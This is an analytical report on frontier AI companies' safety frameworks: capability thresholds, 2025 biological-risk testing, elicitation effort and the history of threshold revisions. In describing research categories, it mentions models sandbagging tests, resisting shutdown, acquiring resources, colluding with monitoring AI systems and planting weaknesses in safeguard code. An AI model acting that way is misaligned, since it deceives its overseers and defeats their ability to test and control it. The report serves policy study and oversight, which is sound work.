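Nuclear weapons may fail OpenAI's plausibility criterion, because good advice doesn't produce enriched uranium. But the measurability criterion would exclude them even if a group had already stolen the material and lacked only the expertise to use it. A model's ability to supply that expertise would meet the other four criteria, but it still wouldn't qualify for a threshold, because OpenAI holds that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". If the government gave OpenAI's testers access to the classified information, the ability could become measurable without becoming more dangerous.

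The criterion is defensible, since a promise about an untestable ability is hard to keep or to check. But whether an ability is measurable also depends on how hard a company tries to measure it. A company that spends little on tests for an ability can truthfully keep calling it unmeasurable, and so avoid committing to anything about it.

The criterion also allows lenient judgments. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release, and include questions about fixing laboratory problems. OpenAI accepts these tests as close enough proxies for the danger. It could presumably write similar questions about persuasion, and its first framework already described levels of persuasive ability that experimenters might compare with human writing.

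### Abilities without thresholds

OpenAI placed five abilities in its research categories. Nuclear and radiological weapons are one. The other four concern what a model might do on its own:

- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction, tricking people along the way if necessary.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, as well as copying.
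- Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on tests.
- Undermining safeguards covers such things as colluding with the AI systems that monitor the model, or planting weaknesses in the code of its safeguards.

In 2023, OpenAI's "model autonomy" category covered long independent action, replication and self-improvement. OpenAI later kept a threshold for self-improvement, arguing that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration of AI progress was a distinct danger that needed its own tests. It thought the threat models for the other two were not yet mature enough.

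This loosened the policy on replication considerably. Under the first framework, a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal human instruction was at the critical level, and OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that remained critical after safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, the potential response to replication is to make it a tracked category, which would require nothing until someone wrote a threshold for it.

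The other research categories have no thresholds of their own, but they can change how OpenAI responds to the abilities it does track. If a model that has reached High in cybersecurity also shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI plans to require a report on the safeguards against the model causing harm by itself. If such a model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI must account for this when it argues that they are adequate. This leaves a gap, because a model with a great deal of autonomy would trigger neither requirement if it stayed below High in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

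A threshold for sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during testing, would make little sense. Sandbagging does no harm by itself, but it makes the results of every other test unreliable. A model could also hide its ability to sandbag, so a reassuring result might mean either that the model was honest or that it was good at concealment. OpenAI plans to look for testing methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model would have scored if it had tried. Setting that limit requires the developer to estimate the ability the model has concealed, but it can at least choose a high estimate.

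OpenAI committed to developing threat models and tests in all five areas, and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It also promised periodic reviews, but set no deadline for either giving an ability a threshold or removing it from the list.

### How far other companies agree

METR's survey dates from December 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest revision. Going by the threat models it lists, eleven of the twelve companies covered biological weapons in some form. Cohere, the exception, concentrated on more everyday harms such as malware, discrimination and insecure code. Ten companies named cyberattacks, and six named automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA named persuasion or manipulation, and only Magic named autonomous replication. These figures overstate the agreement on thresholds, because METR included capabilities that a company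 was only studying, as Anthropic was with cyberattacks.

The twelve companies did not reach these conclusions independently. OpenAI credits Anthropic for the format of its capability and safeguards reports, and Meta for help with the criteria. Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI among the sources that informed its framework. Anthropic wrote its first policy with substantial advice from ARC Evals, and in 2024 it drew partly on conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

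Some of the frameworks also share wording. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, grades CBRN weapons risk on four levels that closely follow OpenAI's first framework. In both, a model at "medium" helps an expert make a known weapon. At "high", it helps an expert make a new one, or helps someone with basic or moderate training make a known one. At "critical", both use the phrase "highly dangerous novel threat".

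OpenAI and Google DeepMind seem to have decided independently on at least persuasion and nuclear weapons, so copying does not explain every choice. Google DeepMind published its first list five months after OpenAI's and left persuasion out, then added manipulation after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The two companies also moved in opposite directions on nuclear weapons.

Evidence also supports some of the shared choices, although much of it came after the companies had made them. METR cites biological risk assessments by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND. OpenAI concluded that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Findings like this are a stronger reason to keep biology on the lists than the number of companies that name it.

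Companies run expensive studies mostly on dangers they have already named, so there is much less evidence about the capabilities their lists leave out. Shared lists make it easier to compare companies, but anything overlooked in the first few lists was probably also overlooked in the lists that borrowed from them.

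## When tests cannot show whether a threshold has been crossed

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model without knowing whether it had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. All three added safeguards anyway. Their tests were good at showing that weak models were below the threshold, but poor at identifying dangerous models.

### Ruling out and ruling in

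Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test sets tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should manage, so a model that does badly is probably below the threshold. A rule-in test sets tasks that only a model above the threshold should manage. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests typically require a trial with human participants and are much harder to carry out.

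Passing a rule-out test is little evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, because many harmless models can pass it too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the knowledge covered by its multiple-choice tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing severe harm.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models have the dangerous ability, so any one model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous before testing. Of the dangerous models, 190 (95 percent) pass the test, and so do 480 (60 percent) of the 800 harmless ones. Since 190 of the 670 models that pass are dangerous, passing raises a model's chance of being dangerous only to 28 percent. Of the 330 that fail, 10 are dangerous, so failing lowers the chance to 3 percent.

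| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Easy, with better models | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Hard | 50% | 2% | 86% | 11% |

As models in general learn more biology, nearly all of them pass the easy test, so a pass barely changes the chance that a model is dangerous (second row). Passing the hard test is strong evidence of danger, but a model that fails it still has an 11 percent chance of being dangerous.

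Adding more easy tests helps less than one might expect. Passing five tests with the pass rates in the first row would raise the chance to 71 percent if the results were independent, but they are not, because a model with broad knowledge of biology is likely to pass all five whether or not it could guide anyone through laboratory work.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI of eight companies' tests, Ho and Berg (2025) found that models scored near the maximum on most of the public tests. The best of these was the Virology Capabilities Test, an exam with images that asks about practical problems textbooks rarely cover. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the average expert virologist on it, but Anthropic had judged that model to be safely below the threshold, so in the company's view a model could beat the experts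 on this test without having crossed the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, whose security requirements it had narrowed earlier that month. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed these safeguards. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

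The evidence included a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent.

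| Test | Anthropic's mark | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to the internet group | Up to 2.8 times: acceptable risk. From 5 times: significant extra risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Below 0.50: ruled out. Above 0.80: ruled in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Virology examination with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
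| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task. In the planning trial, it stayed within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, and every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This was sensible because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have scored more than 2.8 times as high, which is outside the acceptable range.

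The trial's upper mark may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25 percent is 125 percent. Anthropic did not publish the range of the scale, but if it stops at 100, no model could have scored that high. Anthropic's alternative, a raw gain of 0.8, has the same problem if it means 80 percentage points, since that would require a score of 105 percent. In that case, the trial could show that a model had not crossed the threshold, but never that it had.

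Sonnet 4's results also fell between the two marks on both virology tasks, a range that Anthropic said required further evaluation. The company still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, citing its much lower scores and Deloitte's view that it performed like its predecessor. By contrast, Deloitte's experts had found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process.

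Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had crossed a threshold, or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. When Anthropic announced that it had activated these safeguards, it mentioned this rule but presented the decision mainly as a precaution. The company had made that decision before the tests were complete. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that the model needed them, partly to gain practice with them.

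Anthropic said that it was still evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. It also observed that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. In September 2026, it still had no firm answer for Claude Mythos 5.1. By then, a score of 0.80 on the long virology tasks was considered only "notable", though in 2025 it had been enough to rule a model in.

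### ChatGPT agent

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach High. It acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people might develop biological weapons, but thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding on safeguards. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, said this was the first model the company classified as High for biological risk.

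The system card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, concedes that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The scores had not jumped:

- On 350 questions about virology problems, the model did no better than earlier ones. All the models OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40 percent.
- On 108 questions about repairing faulty laboratory procedures, it did better than OpenAI's other models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, who scored 42 percent.
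- On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, it beat the 63 percent that marked the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but not the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.
- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, chosen by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it answered four correctly. OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it would most help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. Its mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

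OpenAI based its decision on accumulated progress. Its previous models had been close to the High threshold, and it believed that recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together move a model past it. If each model is only slightly better than the last, a company that compares it only with its predecessor will never find a crossing. OpenAI's threshold in principle avoids this problem, because it compares a model's help with the tools of 2021. But no test result showed which step crossed the threshold, so OpenAI had to choose one.

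Fortune (2025) reported the same reasoning from Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said the company had activated the safeguards despite the lack of definitive evidence. The safeguards included refusals and a system that sends suspicious requests to experts for review. OpenAI also applied the High classification to the reasoning version of GPT-5 without definitive evidence, according to its *GPT-5* system card.

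### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below a Critical Capability Level to give warning before a model reaches it. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model gave more detailed and sometimes more accurate answers than its predecessors, and helped with some stages of some routes to harm. Google DeepMind needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level, and added safeguards in the meantime.

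In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the threshold. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert, although it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on a set of questions about laboratory research and about the same on the virology examination.

Google DeepMind changed the threshold between the two reports. The old threshold covered significant assistance to an actor with few resources that substantially increased the ability to cause mass casualties. The new one covers help to actors with low to medium resources that would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance.

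The evidence on Gemini 3 Pro supports a reassuring verdict. The model's answers were generally accurate, but they contained little new information and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Outside testers thought it could save time for people with technical training but was little help, and sometimes a hindrance, to those with less. However, Google DeepMind published neither the level that triggers its alert nor the analysis that cleared Deep Think, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from better evidence and how much from the new definition.

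### Novices in the laboratory

The tests behind these three decisions took place on computers or on paper. People who doubt that AI makes biological weapons much more likely often argue that making them takes practical skill that comes only from doing the work. Ho and Berg thought this objection somewhat overstated, since expert virologists do not treat manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles. But they agreed that only physical trials could address it. Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial of how much a model helps people only for Anthropic, and that trial was the planning exercise.

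The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger experiment from June to August 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

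Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. But with so few successes, the trial was also unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

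Other measures suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The upper end of the range is the most useful result because it suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances at a typical task.

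The trial could overstate or understate the risk. Participants were given a laboratory, which an attacker would have to find. But an attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks and care much more about the outcome.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with models of the same generation. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. The studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 does not measure the effect of working in a laboratory. It does suggest that a company should not assume novices who solve biology problems on a computer with AI would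 also succeed in a laboratory.

When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it also drew on preliminary results from a laboratory trial in which Panoplia Laboratories had tested an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their last session. Later that month Anthropic complained that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. By December 2026 the models in the Active Site trial were about a year and a half old.

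An old positive result can still be informative, because if a model from 2025 had clearly enabled novices, its more capable successors presumably would too. But a finding of little or no benefit is not reliable evidence about the next model, so slow trials are poor at showing that a new model is below the threshold. Quick tests can no longer show this either, because the models pass them. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

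### How hard the testers try

To elicit a model's capabilities, testers remove its trained refusals and also give it software tools, rewrite the instructions after failures and let it attempt a task many times. If they do this badly, the model scores too low and looks safer than it is.

In the invented example, a model that failed the easy test had a 3 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose poor elicitation lowers the pass rates to 70 percent for dangerous models and 40 percent for harmless ones. Then 60 dangerous models and 480 harmless ones fail, so a model that fails has an 11 percent chance of being dangerous. A tester who doesn't know that the elicitation was poor will still believe the chance is 3 percent. Easy tests are useful for ruling out danger, and weak elicitation harms that use most.

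Such failures happen easily. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system apparently changed and began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of long chains of searching and calculation. It then scored below the older o3 on two of the tests. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. Even removing refusals does not guarantee the highest score. The finished Opus 4 model did better on one virology task than the versions Anthropic had altered to be more compliant.

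In its first policy, Anthropic tried to control the problem with numbers. It mentioned spending 1 percent of computing on elicitation, and a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from adversaries, because research kept making specific methods obsolete. Anthropic also conceded that evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. The newer requirement has the right aim but is harder to check, since nobody knows how hard an adversary will try or what techniques people will discover after release. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

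People can also fail to draw out a model's abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. In the Active Site trial, participants got useful instructions for growing cells but struggled to get correct designs and materials for another task. Both groups in that trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A trial with people therefore measures the users' skill as well as the model's abilities, so a later group might get more out of the same model.

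Scores can also be too high, for example when a model that can browse finds a test's answers online. OpenAI lowered an earlier result for o3 after removing more of this contamination. But the incentives favour scores that are too low. Ho and Berg note that a company has a reason to test or report too little, because a low score lets it avoid the work of adding safeguards. Weak elicitation also takes less work than thorough elicitation.

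### Rewording the threshold for novel weapons

The wording of a threshold affects what testers must establish, as Anthropic's higher biological threshold shows. The version added in March 2025 covered models that could substantially improve the ability of moderately resourced state programmes to develop biological weapons. The system card for Opus 4 gave three examples of how a model could do this: designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Anthropic called this work preliminary.

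Under the current wording, which Anthropic last revised in May 2026, the threshold depends instead on whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. The hypothetical users are a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, who would take a new weapon from design to use. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic had rewritten the whole policy in February 2026, so some differences from the 2025 version predate May.

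A model that made a state's existing specialists twice as fast might have counted in 2025, but under the present wording it would also have to be able to replace one. That makes the threshold narrower, though it is broader in another way because it no longer depends on a state programme. The question for testers is also clearer, because they can compare a model's work with that of a particular kind of expert.

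They will still struggle to answer it, because a full test would be too dangerous, as with known weapons, and there are so few such experts that it is hard to assemble a good comparison group. Experts can grade how much a model contributes to separate stages, but replacing a specialist also means noticing which stage has gone wrong. The new wording improves the description of the danger more than the means of measuring it.

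### Acting on doubt

All three companies were uncertain and acted as though the danger might be real. Outside observers largely approved. In *Risky Business*, NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's early classification an example for the industry. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

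The case for caution is strong when safeguards are cheap. Suppose a filter costs one unit and would prevent some loss if the model turned out to be dangerous. At a 28 percent chance of danger, the filter is worth having if that loss exceeds about four units, and at 3 percent if it exceeds about 33. A pandemic would cost far more than 33 times the filter's price, so the developer should install the filter whether the model passed or failed the test. This protects the public from a missed danger and gives the company practice, but it means the test has little influence on the decision.

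False alarms have drawbacks, though. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will sometimes block legitimate requests, and they moderately increase the computing needed for each answer. OpenAI trains its models to give the general public only high-level answers on some subjects with peaceful uses, including immunology and genetic engineering, and to withhold step-by-step instructions and help with laboratory problems. A student or a small laboratory without special access loses some of the help that makes the model valuable. If the model was never dangerous, the only benefits of these restrictions were practice and reassurance.

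The precaution is also hard to end. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but with each later model it has been harder to rule out that the threshold has been crossed. Google DeepMind kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro even after finding that the model was below the alert threshold.

Anthropic found that it could run ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. Taking precautions whenever danger cannot be ruled out would be much harder at a higher threshold, where the required response might be to stop development. A company might then pause for years over a harmless model, but if it waited for proof of danger, that proof might come from a disaster. OpenAI has since been unable to rule out the Critical level for cyberattack capability, at which its framework calls for safeguards even during development.

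Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold is an even weaker reason for others to act, because a competitor would want evidence it can check. Much of the evidence in biology is secret, partly for good reasons. The competitor could also reply that the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit, and that Anthropic had never established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold.

A competitor may not have tested its own models for the danger. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg knew of no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A company that runs no tests never gets a worrying result, so it never has to decide whether to be cautious about one.

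## How often thresholds were revised, and whether that was learning or retreat

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its threshold policy, Google DeepMind published four, and OpenAI published two. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. Frequent revisions could mean that a company was learning about a fast-moving technology, or that it moved its thresholds whenever a model came close to them.

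### The ledger

The ledger gives each ability at most one code per version. A threshold is "added" or "removed" when its ability joins or leaves the list of those that call for safeguards. It is "raised" if a model would need more ability than before to cross it, "lowered" if it would need less, and "reworded" if the direction is unclear or mixed. "Response" means a change in what the company must do after a model crosses a threshold, counted once per version. Abilities that a company only tracks or studies do not count as having a threshold, and changes to governance or testing schedules are not counted. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the ledger counts only additions and removals, because their revisions reworded many entries at once.

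| Date | Version | Main changes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version | – |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first | First version | – |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first | First version | – |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | AI research gains a threshold; autonomous replication and cyberattacks lose theirs; the general misuse threshold becomes one for weapons; ASL-3 requirements become less prescriptive | 1 added, 2 removed, 1 reworded, 1 response |
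| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second | Nuclear and radiological weapons gain a threshold; autonomous replication loses its own | 1 added, 1 removed |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | A higher weapons threshold; the AI research threshold splits in two; more detail on safeguards | 1 added, 1 reworded, 1 response |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, second | Persuasion, autonomous replication, and nuclear and radiological weapons lose their thresholds | 3 removed |
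| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | 1 response |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third | Manipulation gains a threshold | 1 added |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Sabotage gains a threshold; nuclear and radiological weapons lose theirs; the lower AI research threshold goes; weapons thresholds reworded; required safeguards become plans and recommendations | 1 added, 1 removed, 1 raised, 1 reworded, 1 response |
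| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | AI research threshold clarified | 1 reworded |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, fourth | Sabotage listed at a lower, "tracked" level | none |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Governance only | none |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Threshold for new weapons reworded | 1 reworded |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | AI research threshold reworded | 1 reworded |

Anthropic's eight revisions contain 17 changes. They added three thresholds, removed three, raised one, lowered none, reworded six, and made four changes to the response. Together, the three companies added five thresholds to their lists and removed seven.

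Five of Anthropic's nine versions appeared within 134 days in 2026. No revision simply lowered a threshold, although the May 2026 rewording lowered one in one respect. The February version required a new weapon to threaten damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but since May comparable damage has been enough.

The totals are a poor measure of how much the changes mattered, because the clarification of April 2026 and the withdrawal of the promise to pause each count as one. The ledger also omits Anthropic's decision in March 2025 to drop its promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. The company explained that thresholds do not naturally come in levels. Two months later it activated ASL-3, and under that promise the tests for ASL-4 would have been due then.

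### Automated AI research, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that automates AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. It added the threshold in October 2024, partly because this ability might be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model crossed the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. The company then had to apply ASL-3 security and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own aims. The higher threshold was a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing the model.

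A model crossed Anthropic's higher threshold if the company observed or projected two years' worth of progress in one year, which it quantified as a 1,000-fold gain. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8-fold a year, and that improvements made after the main training were worth roughly threefold. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, or 35 times 35 over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The result is less precise than it looks because the last of the three factors was an informal estimate.

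The lower threshold was the first to become hard to assess. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic had foreseen this problem when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement, and so did part of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

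Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower threshold. It has a single threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Some of the old concern moved to the new threshold for sabotage. But Anthropic no longer had to decide whether its models could replace a junior researcher, just as that question was becoming hard to answer.

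On the new question, Anthropic's first risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that the report did not adequately support this.

Readers then pointed out that "two years in one" could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress. It called this a minor update on its website, while acknowledging in its changelog "some substantive changes" to match what it had intended.

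### The present test

Under the July 2026 wording, a crossing can happen in two ways. Anthropic's models might be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there might be a dramatic acceleration, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
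- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. Doubling the rate means making two such years' progress in one. Because gains multiply, the result is 9 times 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

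Researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to achieve this. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of discovery without more computing takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The company was therefore right to settle the ambiguity in April, since a threshold at doubled productivity would have been far lower.

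The July revision also excludes the case where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose research is getting harder, and progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI tools but continues at the old pace with them. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the rate itself has not risen. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. It wants to detect the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that speeds up its own development, and admits that this has proved difficult to define.

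The exclusion suits that aim. But a company in this situation would depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff might understand their own research less well than before. The research threshold would not apply to it, though the sabotage threshold still could.

### Met by expectation

By the autumn of 2026, the dispute was over whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in an unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold, though most of the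 relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published a broader assessment the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The threshold is two, so the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it. Outsiders can't judge this much better, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

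Anthropic announced its position in the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 2 November it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, though it had not observed the doubling in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

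The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects. This makes sense, since benchmark results come after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend may recognise the acceleration too late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that this had happened to it before. But the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast.

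The distinction between a met threshold and a model that has crossed it also affects when Anthropic must obtain an outside review. Anthropic must do so for a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Read literally, a determination about future models does not by itself trigger this requirement, because it does not make any present model highly capable.

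### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, a fivefold rate would mean a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at Anthropic's own threshold. Critical is therefore much harder to reach through acceleration than Anthropic's threshold, but a model may reach High well before that threshold because High depends on how much the model helps individual researchers.

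Google DeepMind's September 2025 wording sets one threshold for acceleration and another for automation. A model reaches the first if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, but the wording doesn't put a number on "substantially". It reaches the second if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Because the acceleration threshold depends on progress that has already happened, it is easier to check than Anthropic's but gives later warning.

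### The February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy allowed it to use temporary measures if the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, provided they gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do that, it had to replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the model's files. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security safeguards were in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

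The rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is greatest for automated research:

| | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic undertakes | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case about misaligned models | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, better internal testing of safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
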